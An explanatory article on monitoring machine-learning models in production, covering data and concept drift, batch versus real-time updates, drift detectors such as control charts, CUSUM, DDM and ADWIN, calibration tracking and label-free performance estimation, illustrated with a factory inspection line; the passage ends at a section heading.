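# Monitoring machine-learning systems in operation and choosing between quality-checked batch updates and real-time updates

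## Why deployed models need updates and how they get them

A machine-learning model learns from examples how to do a task, such as telling a cracked casting from a sound one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its answers on the examples are right often enough. Once the model is in use, those examples start to go out of date. The operator has to notice when the answers get worse and change the model without causing new problems. Some operators collect new data, train a new version, test it and release it at intervals. Others let the model keep learning while it is in use, so that it changes within seconds or minutes of new data arriving.

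In a factory that makes metal pump housings, for example, a camera over the conveyor photographs each housing, and the photograph is the model's input. The model computes a score between 0 and 1, and the line rejects the housing if the score is above a threshold. That decision is the output. The label is the true answer, whether the housing really was faulty, and it comes from an inspector, a pressure test further down the line or a customer's complaint. In training, engineers use photographs whose labels they already know. Serving is the use of the finished model on new housings, and the serving model is the version whose outputs the line acts on today. Engineers usually keep snapshots, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at one moment, so that they can test a version, release it or go back to it.

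### Changes that raise no error message

If the lamp over the conveyor dims during the winter, the photographs get darker, but the same scratches still count as faults. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and true answers stays the same. It can ruin a model trained on bright pictures, though the harm depends heavily on the kind of disturbance. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), a comparison of methods for visual inspection in factories, measured three fault detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random faulty part a higher score than a random sound one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). All three scored about 0.91 on clean pictures, but they fell to 0.74, 0.65 and 0.49 when noise, blur, shadows and colour shifts were added artificially. On a separate dataset, where the real lighting, background and camera angle changed, the same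 detectors lost less than 0.04.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If the customer rewrites the specification so that a two-millimetre scratch that used to pass now counts as a fault, the same photograph gets a different label. That drift is abrupt because it happens on a particular date. Drift can also be gradual, as when inspectors grow stricter about discolouration over many months, or recurring, as when the line alternates between two customers with different tolerances and an old snapshot fits again every few weeks. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) describes a case from American records. After Medicare, the public insurer for older people, stopped paying for inpatient consultations, the share of patients with congestive heart failure who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, and the diagnosis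 suddenly became a poor predictor of a consultation after having been a good one.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) add label shift, a change in how often each answer occurs. The factory would see this if a bad delivery of castings doubled the share of faulty housings. They also note that the different kinds of drift rarely occur alone.

Data can also be corrupted on the way to the model. If a software update to the camera swaps the red and blue channels, the model has to judge housings in colours that weren't in its training data, although nothing on the production line has changed. A similar fault occurred in the insurance records. Around 2018, laboratories switched to a different formula for estimating kidney function and filed the results under a new code. A model from 2017 could correctly predict a low result and still be marked wrong because the result was filed under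 the new code. Once Ji and colleagues merged the codes, the 2017 model did as well on the 2018 data as a model from 2018, without any changes to the model itself.

None of these cases would have produced an error message. Software raises an error when a file is missing, a format is wrong or a server fails to answer. A model, however, turns any photograph of the right dimensions into a number between 0 and 1, so the line keeps moving. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources, point out that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse, and that errors in data preparation can reach otherwise healthy models unnoticed. Such a decline in output quality is usually called silent degradation.

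### Batch updates and real-time updates

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether a model suited to future data could be built from past snapshots, by averaging them or extending their trend. On tasks ranging from news summaries to satellite images, no method consistently beat using the latest snapshot. Operators therefore need new data, and they have two ways of getting it into the model.

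A batch update is a new version of the model that engineers train on collected data, test, and then release in place of the old one. In the factory, they might gather a month of photographs and verdicts, train overnight, compare the new version with the old on housings that neither was trained on, and install it at the weekend. A real-time update changes the serving model within seconds or minutes of new data arriving, with automatic checks at most. Each time an inspector enters a verdict, the learning procedure adjusts the parameters slightly, so the updated model is used for the next housing.

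The difference in speed is smaller than it looks, because the time from a new event to a changed output has four parts:

waiting for labels + training + testing + rollout

Suppose the customer's new coating first appears on a Monday. Inspectors take two days to return verdicts on the first coated housings, training takes six hours, testing takes a day, and rollout to all the lines takes another six hours, for a total of three and a half days. Training on a computer twice as fast would save three hours. A real-time system would cut the last day and a half to minutes, but it would still wait two days for the verdicts unless it learned from something other than labels. The wait between an output and its label is called the label delay, and faster computing does not shorten it. In the insurance study, the models predicted events in the following three months, so nobody could mark a prediction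 as wrong until those months had passed.

Releasing new versions at intervals adds to this delay. A serving model's staleness is the age of the newest data it has learned from. The word also refers to the loss of quality that comes with that age. If the factory releases a new version every thirty days, the newest data is three and a half days old on the day of release and thirty-three and a half days old just before the next one. How much accuracy the model loses as a result varies from task to task, so an operator has to measure it.

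How often a model is updated and how thoroughly each update is tested are separate questions, though people often confuse them. An operator could retrain once a quarter and install the result unchecked, which gives old data and no protection. Another could train a new version every hour and release it only after it passes an automatic test on several thousand labelled photographs. However, a test that takes a day rules out responding within the hour, even though it can fit an hourly schedule because versions can queue. Tests also need labels, which are scarcest for conditions that have just appeared.

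A model can degrade silently under either update method. With batch updates, its parameters stay fixed between releases while the lamp dims and the specification changes. With real-time updates, it can learn something wrong. If a new inspector on the night shift marks shallow cracks as sound, by morning the model lets shallow cracks through, and no one has tested that version. The same verdicts could enter a batch update, but engineers would have a chance to catch them in the test before release.

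The second route can be hard to detect even with monitoring. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of degradation in medical systems, cites work on hospital records in which repeated updates could raise the rate of false alarms while the AUC appeared stable. AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so if all the scores rise without changing the ranking, AUC stays the same while more healthy patients cross the alarm threshold. In the same work, retraining on the full history held up better than incremental updates on recent data alone.

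A system can also become less reliable while its parameters stay fixed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes this in language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks over many sessions and keep a memory between them. As that memory drifts, the agents can become less reliable even though their replies are still well-formed.

### How common ageing is

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, set out to count the models that age. They took 32 datasets from four fields (weather, delays in hospital examinations, flight delays and share prices) and four standard kinds of model, from a simple linear one to a neural network, which made 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated deployments many times over. They picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and then tested the model on data from some random number of days later. Their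 measure was the ratio

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where t₀ is the training date, dT the model's age in days and MSE the mean squared error. A ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled since training.

Vela and colleagues kept only models that predicted well at the start and only datasets without abrupt changes or gaps, which made degradation less likely. Quality still degraded with age in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. In some pairs the error climbed slowly, while in others the model worked well for a year and then failed quickly. Some models kept a steady median error while the spread around it widened, so their typical predictions still looked fine but their bad ones got worse. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year while a linear model stayed accurate throughout, which is why the researchers argue that data drift alone cannot explain ageing.

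The 91% figure is widely repeated but needs careful interpretation. It counts slow rises in error together with sudden collapses, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a typical model loses. All the tasks involved predicting a quantity, and none used images. The larger problem is that the study compares each model with its own past performance, and a model's error can rise because the later period is harder for anyone to predict. Using random training dates averages out part of this effect but would not remove a steady trend towards harder data.

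Ji and colleagues tested for shifts differently. They trained one model on last year's data and another on this year's, tested both on this year's data, and counted a shift only if the newer model was clearly better. They found shifts in 98 (9.7%) of 1,010 medical prediction tasks from 2015 to 2020, and 62 of those were in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also ran the older comparison on the same tasks. It flagged 72, including 35 that their stricter test did not confirm, and missed 61 that their test found. Their test is the right one for deciding whether to update, since there is little point in replacing a model if a new one would do no better.

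Ji and colleagues still found ageing in 93.0% of the tasks, in the sense that last year's model did worse for at least one group of patients. Their algorithm searched for such groups, which raises the figure, but they confirmed each finding on data not used in the search. A factory's average over all housings could similarly hide a failure on one variant. The two studies' results also differ partly because they used different tasks and compared models of different ages, with Ji and colleagues looking only one year back.

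*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a paper on clinical prediction, gives a similar measure for older models. It divides the old model's shortfall in AUC by the fresh model's margin over random guessing, (AUC_fresh − AUC_old) / (AUC_fresh − 0.5), and averages the result over the years. If a fresh model has an AUC of 0.80 and a three-year-old model has 0.77, the old model has lost a tenth of that margin.

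How quickly a model loses accuracy depends on the kind of model and the task. Holzinger and Colletti trained image models on American school portraits from 1905 onwards and tested them on later years. The most accurate models scored near 93% on their training period and lost almost 14 percentage points on later years. The models with the smallest drop lost 7 points, from about 69%. The most accurate models were still well ahead after their loss, at about 79% on average, so a small drop alone is a poor reason to choose a model. When sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points.

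### What an operator can watch

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of safety evidence for machine learning, list four things that an operator can monitor. On the pump line they would look like this:

- Inputs: whether the brightness and sharpness of each photograph lie within the range of the training pictures.
- Environment: whether the lamp, the conveyor speed and the product on the line match what the engineers assumed when they built the model.
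- Internals of the model: whether the parameters in memory are still the ones that the engineers installed, since a hardware fault can alter them.
- Outputs: the scores, the share of housings that the model rejects and, where labels exist, the share of decisions that were right.

The first three give early warnings and can point to a cause. An operator can see that a photograph is too dark before anyone knows whether the model misjudged it. But a change in the inputs doesn't always make a model less accurate. Some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for years on data that visibly drifted, so an operator who retrained at every change in the photographs would do a lot of unnecessary work.

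Outputs give more direct evidence of a model's performance, and some of that evidence takes almost no effort to collect. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) advises plants to investigate when the share of carpet that a model flags suddenly changes, because new yarn lots, dye batches and patterns shift what counts as normal. It proposes that inspectors judge the flagged pieces instead of scanning every metre. Their judgments also supply labels, but not for the faults that the model missed. A change in the flag rate may come from a problem with either the model or the carpet, and Naveed and colleagues warn that a shift in outputs does not by itself establish worse performance.

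Concept drift can occur without even that hint. When the customer tightens the specification, the photographs look the same as last week, the lamp is fine and the parameters are intact. A fixed model produces the same kinds of output from the same kinds of input, so the reject rate does not change. Every figure on the dashboard is normal while the line ships housings that the customer will send back. Only comparing outputs with labels reveals the fault. Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, only two monitor concept drift.

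## Monitoring outputs when true answers arrive

When labels arrive, an operator can measure silent degradation directly by counting how often the serving model is wrong. On the pump line, the monitoring software would go through five steps:

1. Log each output under the housing's serial number, with the photograph, the score, the time and the version of the model.
2. Join the inspector's verdict to that record when it comes in.
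3. Score the output as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right.
4. Compare the share of errors among recent housings with a baseline, such as the error rate on the holdout set (labelled cases kept out of training) when the version was released.
5. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit that the engineers set in advance.

The version number matters because verdicts take two days. If a new version is installed at the weekend, the verdicts on Friday's housings arrive after the change, and without the number the old version's mistakes would count against the new one. Under real-time updates the version can change with every verdict, so the software has to score the output it stored. Running today's model on Friday's photograph would overstate the model's accuracy if it has since learned from that photograph.

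Prequential evaluation avoids this by scoring the model on each new case before it learns from that case. Every housing is first a test and then a training example. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, recommend the method for models that keep changing, and it still works if only some of the cases get labels. The simplest version averages all the errors since the start, but after a good year a bad week hardly moves that average. They therefore either average over the most recent cases only or give old cases less and less weight:

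S(i) = e(i) + α · S(i−1)

N(i) = 1 + α · N(i−1)

error rate = S(i) / N(i)

Here e(i) is the score of case i (1 or 0) and α is a number just below 1. With α = 0.999, the result behaves roughly like an average over the last 1,000 cases, and the software has to store only two numbers.

### Control charts and CUSUM

An error rate varies by chance even when nothing has changed. A control chart, a tool that factories have long used for measurements such as bolt diameters, sets a limit that chance alone rarely exceeds. If the model is wrong on a share p of housings and the errors are independent, the error rate in a window of n housings has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The usual limit lies three standard deviations above the baseline:

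limit = p + 3 · √(p(1−p)/n)

For a baseline error rate of 4% and windows of 500 housings, the standard deviation is 0.88 percentage points and the limit is about 6.6%, so 34 or more errors in a window raise an alarm. If the error rate is still 4%, about one window in 450 raises a false alarm.

If the error rate rises to 6%, the average window contains 30 errors, which is below the limit, and only about one window in four reaches 34. On average, the alarm comes after four windows, or 2,000 labelled housings. A rise to 10% would nearly always trigger the alarm in the first full window. Larger windows would bring the limit closer to the baseline, but the operator would wait longer for each result.

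The chart is slow on small rises because it forgets each window when the next one begins. Two windows at 6.4% are more suspicious than one, yet neither raises an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the evidence forward. It keeps a running total C that starts at zero and changes with each label:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + e(t) − k)

The allowance k lies between the error rate the operator accepts and the rate that should raise an alarm, so here it would be 0.05. Each correct output lowers the total by 0.05 and each error raises it by 0.95. At a 4% error rate, the total tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. At 6%, it rises by about 0.01 per housing, and the alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold h. With h = 15, false alarms are about as rare as on the control chart, but CUSUM detects the rise to 6% after roughly 1,300 labelled housings instead of 2,000.

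How well such a test detects change depends heavily on the error measure it is given. Gama and colleagues tried the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that uses the running mean as its baseline, on four simulated data streams with two learning methods each. When they gave it the error averaged over the whole history, it missed an abrupt change in seven of the eight combinations and took 19,698 cases to detect it in the eighth. When they used a fading factor of 0.997, which gives older errors less weight, it took 836 cases in that combination.

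### DDM and ADWIN

A chart or a CUSUM needs a baseline, which an operator may not have for a new product. *Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, introduced the drift detection method (DDM), which finds a baseline as it runs. After each label, DDM computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1−p)/i), where i is the number of cases. It saves the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. When p + s reaches the saved p plus twice the saved s, DDM gives a warning and starts storing cases. At the saved p plus three times the saved s, it declares drift, and the system trains a new model on the cases stored since the warning. If the error rate falls back before then, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

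This choice of training data reduced a decision tree's error on the final day of a record of Australian electricity prices to 10.4%, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. But DDM averages errors over all cases since its last reset, so it detects drift more slowly the longer the model has been stable. If the error rises from 4% to 6%, DDM needs about 1,900 more cases to declare drift after 2,000 stable cases, and about 3,300 more after 20,000.

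ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, drops old cases when they no longer match the new ones. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that nobody has to guess the right window length. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. For each cut it compares the two average error rates. If they differ by more than a bound ε, it discards the oldest cases and tries again, and a shrinking window counts as an alarm. The basic bound is

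ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4n/δ) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n is the length of the whole window and δ the chance of a false alarm that the operator accepts at each step. The bound falls as both parts grow, so a small difference needs many cases on each side. Dividing δ by n allows for the number of cuts.

This bound holds for any errors between 0 and 1, so it is loose for a model that is rarely wrong. With δ = 0.05 and 20,000 stable cases at a 4% error rate, it would probably never detect a rise to 6%. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a version that uses the variance of the errors and would need about 4,600 cases to detect that rise.

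These counts become days only once the operator knows how fast labels arrive. Detection takes the label delay plus the time to collect enough labels. If inspectors label 250 housings a day and each verdict takes two days, the rise from 4% to 6% would take this long to detect:

| Method | Labelled cases needed | Days until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart, windows of 500 | 2,000 | 10 |
| CUSUM | 1,300 | 7 |
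| DDM, after 20,000 stable cases | 3,300 | 15 |
| ADWIN with the variance bound, after 20,000 stable cases | 4,600 | 20 |

The table isn't a ranking, because only the first two rows have matching false-alarm rates and the CUSUM was tuned to this rise. If the line makes 1,000 housings a day, the control chart's ten days mean about 200 extra wrong decisions. Labelling twice as many housings would cut the ten days to six, but more labelling can't remove the two-day delay. In the insurance study by Ji and colleagues, outcomes took three months to settle, and a delay that long would outweigh everything else in the table.

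### Testing again and again

If an operator uses an ordinary significance test instead of a control limit, the chance of a false alarm grows each time the test is repeated. When nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of giving a false alarm, but an operator who tests each day's new labels has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in twenty days (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the operator instead tests all the data collected so far each day, the chance grows more slowly, but it still grows.

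In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used a simulation to show that repeated checking raises the error rate of an ordinary confidence limit. They drew up to 1,000 values from a process that never changed and computed a lower confidence limit for its mean, set to be wrong 10% of the time. The error rate stayed within 10% when they computed the limit once, at a fixed sample size, but soon exceeded it when they recomputed the limit as data came in. Dividing the permitted 10% among all the checks keeps the overall error rate within 10%, but it ignores how much successive checks have in common, so the limits become so loose that the test misses real changes.

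Their solution is a confidence limit that holds at all times at once, so an operator can look after every label and stop whenever there is reason to. The procedure has three parts:

- From the holdout set, compute an upper limit U on the model's error rate before deployment.
- After each new label, compute a lower limit L on its average error rate since deployment, using a formula that stays valid however often anyone looks.
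- Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the rise in error that the operator is willing to tolerate.

If the average never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The tolerance ε also keeps harmless changes from raising alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and found that only one, moving the digit within the frame, consistently harmed their model, although a person would arguably see it as the mildest distortion.

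The guarantee requires labels, starting with those in the holdout set. If δ = 0.05 is split evenly between the two limits and U is calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, a holdout set of 1,000 housings with 4% errors gives a U of 8.3%. A lasting rise to 6% would stay below U and almost never raise an alarm, however many labels arrived. About 18,400 holdout cases would bring U down to 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter formulas that need fewer cases, but a small holdout set still limits what the test can detect.

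Another weakness is that the test averages errors over all cases since deployment. If the model's error rate is 4% for the first 10,000 housings and then rises to 6%, the average takes another 10,000 housings to reach 5%. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them fires. The guarantee is then an average of at least 1/δ cases between false alarms. With δ = 0.05 that is only 20 cases, so an operator has to choose a far smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a detector of this general kind whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

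*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by adding synthetic ones. For example, a second model might label 10,000 housings while inspectors label 200. The method estimates the error rate from the second model's labels, uses the inspected housings to measure how far off that estimate is, and subtracts the difference. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, though a poor one saves few true labels. The inspected housings must be a random sample, so they can't be only those the monitored model flagged.

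All these tests make assumptions about how errors relate to each other. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a model that forecasts the next 96 time steps and makes a new forecast at every step. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values, so one odd reading worsens many scores in a row. The test they used is valid at any time only if the order of the scores carries no information. In simulations where nothing went wrong, it should have given at most about 3 false alarms in 60 runs. It gave 2 or 3 when each forecast had its own true values, but 58 or 59 when the true values overlapped. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee as long as the model itself did not learn. A plant that predicts tool wear for the next eight hours and repeats the prediction every minute would have the same problem.

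### Calibration, subgroups and rare faults

The model's scores contain more information than the error rate, which records only whether each decision was right. If the scores are meant as probabilities, their sum over 10,000 housings is the predicted number of faults. Dividing that sum by the actual number of faults gives the calibration ratio, which is 1 if both are 400. If an update then inflates every score by a quarter, the ratio rises to 1.25. AUC would not reveal this inflation, and it could have the same limitation in the work on hospital records.

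A good ratio doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. On a line with 4% faults, a model that gave every housing a score of 0.04 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell a cracked housing from a sound one. Operators can also track normalized entropy, which is the model's log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average rate. Log loss is a penalty that grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. A normalized entropy of 1 means the model predicts no better than the average rate. On this line, always predicting 4% gives a log loss of 0.168, so a model with a log loss of 0.10 has a normalized entropy of 0.6.

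A separate chart for each product can catch failures that barely change the overall error rate. Suppose a variant makes up 5% of the housings and the model's error rate on it jumps from 4% to 24%. The overall rate rises only to 5%, and the main control chart would need about 11,000 labelled housings on average to raise an alarm. A separate chart for the variant would probably raise one within the first 500 housings, which would include about 25 of that variant. But three-sigma limits are unreliable for such small numbers. Four errors in 25 would exceed the limit, and at the normal error rate that happens in 1.7% of windows, over seven times as often as a false alarm on the main chart. A plant with twenty such charts could expect a false alarm about every three windows.

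Rare faults cause a similar shortage. If 2% of housings are cracked, a model that passes every housing has an error rate of only 2%, so the operator should chart missed cracks separately. With a normal miss rate of 10% and windows of 100 cracked housings, the limit is 19%, but filling one window takes 5,000 labelled housings. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper, recommends choosing which cases to label to get more information from scarce labels.

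### Instagram's model-health measures

Instagram had trouble monitoring prediction quality once it had far more models than people to watch them. At the start of 2023 it had on the order of ten models running on graphics processors, which staff released and monitored by hand, according to the summary of a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference. By 2025 it had more than 1,000 models, which rank posts, comments and notifications. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that "quality issues went unnoticed" because teams had no common definition of prediction quality and a slightly worse ranking is hard to notice. Counting successful requests didn't reveal these issues, because a model that shows cooking videos to a golf enthusiast has still answered the request.

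Meta's engineers first built a registry that lists every model in service, what it does and how important it is. Before that, an engineer who received an alarm had to ask the model's owners whether it mattered. They then tracked the calibration ratio and normalized entropy in real time for each kind of action that a model predicts, such as a like or a comment, and set a healthy range for both metrics. A model counts as stable only if all its predictions are within range. The registry stores the ranges, and automatic alerts use them. This also addresses the false alarms that old models set off at releases because teams had not moved their alerts to the new version.

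Meta reports that teams have since found hidden problems and fixed them faster, but it doesn't say how many problems they found or how long detection took, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The all-or-nothing rule also makes false alarms more likely for models with many predictions. If 1,000 models each made three predictions and Meta checked two measures for each, there would be 6,000 comparisons per round. At the control chart's false-alarm rate, about 13 of them would raise an alarm even if nothing were wrong. Engineers can at least use the ranking of models by importance to decide which alarms to look at first. Instagram also learns quickly whether a user clicked, an advantage that few factories share.

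### When the model learns from the same labels

The methods so far work best on a model that stays fixed between releases. If a change raises a fixed model's error rate from 4% to 10%, the rate stays high until someone acts, and the CUSUM described above reaches its threshold of 15 after about 300 labels. A model with real-time updates learns from those same labels. If it steadily brings its error rate back to 4% over 200 labels, the CUSUM total climbs only to about 4 before falling, and there is no alarm because learning reduces the errors before enough of them accumulate.

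Han and colleagues observed this in forecasts of quantities such as weather, electricity use and traffic. They kept a large forecasting model frozen and added a small component that corrected its forecasts as true values arrived. The component adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, the length of one forecast, while the frozen model's errors stayed high and could still be used to raise an alarm later. But with feedback that a live system could receive, the corrected forecasts were worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons.

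When a model updates in real time, its error rate can stay flat because it has correctly learned the customer's new specification, or because it has learned to pass shallow cracks from the night-shift inspector. In the second case, the error rate is measured against the inspector's own verdicts, so it stays low while cracked housings leave the plant. To detect such changes, an operator can run a reference model, a frozen and tested version, alongside the updating one. The reference model would keep rejecting the cracked housings, and its disagreements with the inspector would raise its measured error rate. That rate would also rise after the new specification, so when the comparison raises an alarm, someone still has to look at the housings and decide whether the labels or the old model is wrong.

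## Monitoring outputs when true answers are late or missing

A model's measured error rate covers only the cases whose labels have arrived. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a classifier that handles 300 cases a day. With immediate labels, a drift detector raised an alarm soon after the classifier began to get worse. If the labels took a week, the classifier would handle another 2,100 cases before the same alarm. A pump factory that relied on customer complaints instead of inspectors would wait months for labels, and it would never learn which of the housings it scrapped were sound. Until labels arrive, the operator has to judge the model from its inputs and outputs.

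### The share of parts rejected

The easiest output to watch is the share of housings that the model rejects. The software can calculate it every hour, and a control chart works on it as it does on errors. If the line makes 1,000 housings a day and normally rejects 7.2% of them, the three-sigma limit for one day is about 9.7%. A jump to 10.7% would usually cross that limit on the first day, two days before the inspectors' verdicts arrive.

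But the reject rate can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the model, and it can stay the same while the model gets worse. Here are three possible weeks on a line that makes 10,000 housings a week:

| Week | Faulty housings rejected | Sound housings rejected | Share rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 360 of 400 | 360 of 9,600 | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Bad delivery of castings | 720 of 800 | 345 of 9,200 | 10.7% | 4.3% |
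| Dirty lens | 260 of 400 | 460 of 9,600 | 7.2% | 6.0% |

After the bad delivery, the model still catches nine faults in ten and rejects the same proportion of sound housings as before. The extra rejects are nearly all real faults, so an operator who retrained the model or went back to an old snapshot would be changing a model that still works. With the dirty lens, the model misses 100 more faults and rejects 100 more sound housings, so the share rejected stays at 7.2% even though the error rate rises by half.

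Comparing the whole distribution of scores can help, since a dirty lens may push many scores towards the middle without changing how many lie above the threshold. The operator still learns only that the scores have changed, not how many decisions are wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's scores

If the scores are calibrated, they do contain an estimate of the error rate. Calibrated means that of all the housings with a score of 0.7, 70% are really faulty, and so on for every other score. A decision to reject a housing with a score of 0.7 then has a 70% chance of being right, and a decision to pass a housing with a score of 0.1 has a 90% chance. The expected accuracy is the average of these chances. For four housings and a threshold of 0.5:

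| Score | Decision | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | pass | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | pass | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | reject | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | reject | 0.95 |

The average is 3.53 / 4, or about 88%. Nobody has inspected any of the four housings.

The same scores also give the expected number of each kind of mistake. The two housings the model passed contribute 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 expected missed faults, and the two it rejected contribute 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 expected false rejects. Over thousands of housings, an operator can use these sums to estimate the share of faults the model misses, which matters more than accuracy when faults are rare.

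Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, compared this simple average with more complex estimators on synthetic data in which only the inputs changed. The average beat the others in many cases, but the best estimator depended heavily on the case.

The main weakness of this method is its reliance on well-calibrated scores. If a model gives scores of 0.95 to housings of which only 80% are faulty, the estimate for those decisions is 15 percentage points too high. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that deep neural networks are often overconfident and that unequal class sizes often make this worse. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore calibrates each class separately. On the pump line, a single correction for all housings would mostly reflect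 the sound ones, because they make up 96% of the data.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also reports that confidence-based estimates were below the true error rate. It attributes the shortfall to the difference between the mix of classes in the detector's outputs and the mix in the true answers. It proposes measuring how much the output probabilities would have to change to match the mix of labels in the training data, and using that distance as the estimated error rate. On measured radar data, this was more accurate than existing label-free methods. A factory would have to use it carefully, because after the bad delivery of castings the true mix of labels no longer matches the training data, and the method could count correct rejections as errors.

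### Correcting the estimate when the inputs change

Calibration often fails at the moment when an operator most needs the estimate. A score of 0.1 may mean one thing in a bright photograph and another in a dark one. Suppose that 4% of the housings with this score are faulty when the photograph is bright and 20% when it is dark. If a tenth of the reference photographs were dark, a calibration based on them would translate the score into a 5.6% chance of a fault. If the lamp then dims and half of the live photographs are dark, the right figure is 12%. (This assumes that the score of 0.1 is equally common in bright and dark photographs.)

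Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with a method called PAPE, short for probabilistic adaptive performance estimation. It has four steps:

1. Collect labelled reference cases and unlabelled live cases.
2. Train a second classifier to tell live inputs from reference inputs. For each reference case, it gives a probability h that the case comes from the live data.
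3. Turn h into a weight, w = (number of reference cases / number of live cases) · h / (1 − h).
4. Fit the calibration again on the reference cases with these weights, and use it to estimate performance on the live cases.

In the example, dark photographs are five times as common in the live data as in the reference data. With equal numbers of live and reference cases, h is 0.83 for a dark photograph and the weight is 5. A bright photograph gets a weight of 0.56. Averaging 4% and 20% with these weights gives the correct 12%. PAPE needs only the serving model's scores and decisions, so the model doesn't change.

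Importance weighting, an older method, multiplies each of the model's actual mistakes on the reference cases by the same weights. A single mistake on a dark photograph then counts five times, so the estimate is unstable when there are few such photographs. PAPE gives a steadier estimate because it uses probabilities instead of individual mistakes.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on American census data, using five yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting income or employment, in each of the 50 states. For every task and state, they trained five standard kinds of model on 2015 data and used labelled 2016 data as the reference. They divided the 2017 and 2018 data into chunks of 2,000 people, estimated each model's performance on each chunk without labels, and compared the estimate with the measured performance. After they removed cases with too little reference data or a model worse than guessing,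 959 combinations of model and dataset remained, with 36,557 chunks.

The table gives the average gap between estimated and measured performance, in standard errors. One standard error is the typical amount a measure varies by chance between samples of 2,000. F1 combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
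|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Calibrated scores, without the correction | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. PAPE would be off by about 0.9 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for an operator who assumed that nothing had changed. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.7 points, even if the model's performance never changed, so a better method could not reduce the error much at this sample size.

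Most of the gain came from using calibrated scores, and the correction added less on average. The correction mattered more in chunks where performance had changed a lot. When performance had changed by no more than two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough. Two of the other methods compared were worse at estimating accuracy than that assumption, so an operator should test a label-free estimator on past data before relying on it.

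Three of the four researchers who produced the results in the table worked at NannyML, which makes monitoring software. The results come from census data with few columns, and Białek and colleagues say that PAPE works best on data of this kind. A photograph has millions of pixel values, so a second classifier might learn to tell live photographs from reference ones almost perfectly. The weights would then be close to zero for nearly all the reference cases. The factory could feed the second classifier a few measurements instead, such as brightness and sharpness, but the correction would then miss any change that those measurements don't capture.

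PAPE also can't calculate weights for inputs that never occurred in the reference data, such as a new kind of housing, or account for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that label-free estimators commonly assume that only the inputs change. In practice, a change in the population can coincide with corrupted data, for instance if the factory switches to a new supplier in the same week that a camera update swaps two colour channels.

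### Comparing disagreement on old and new data

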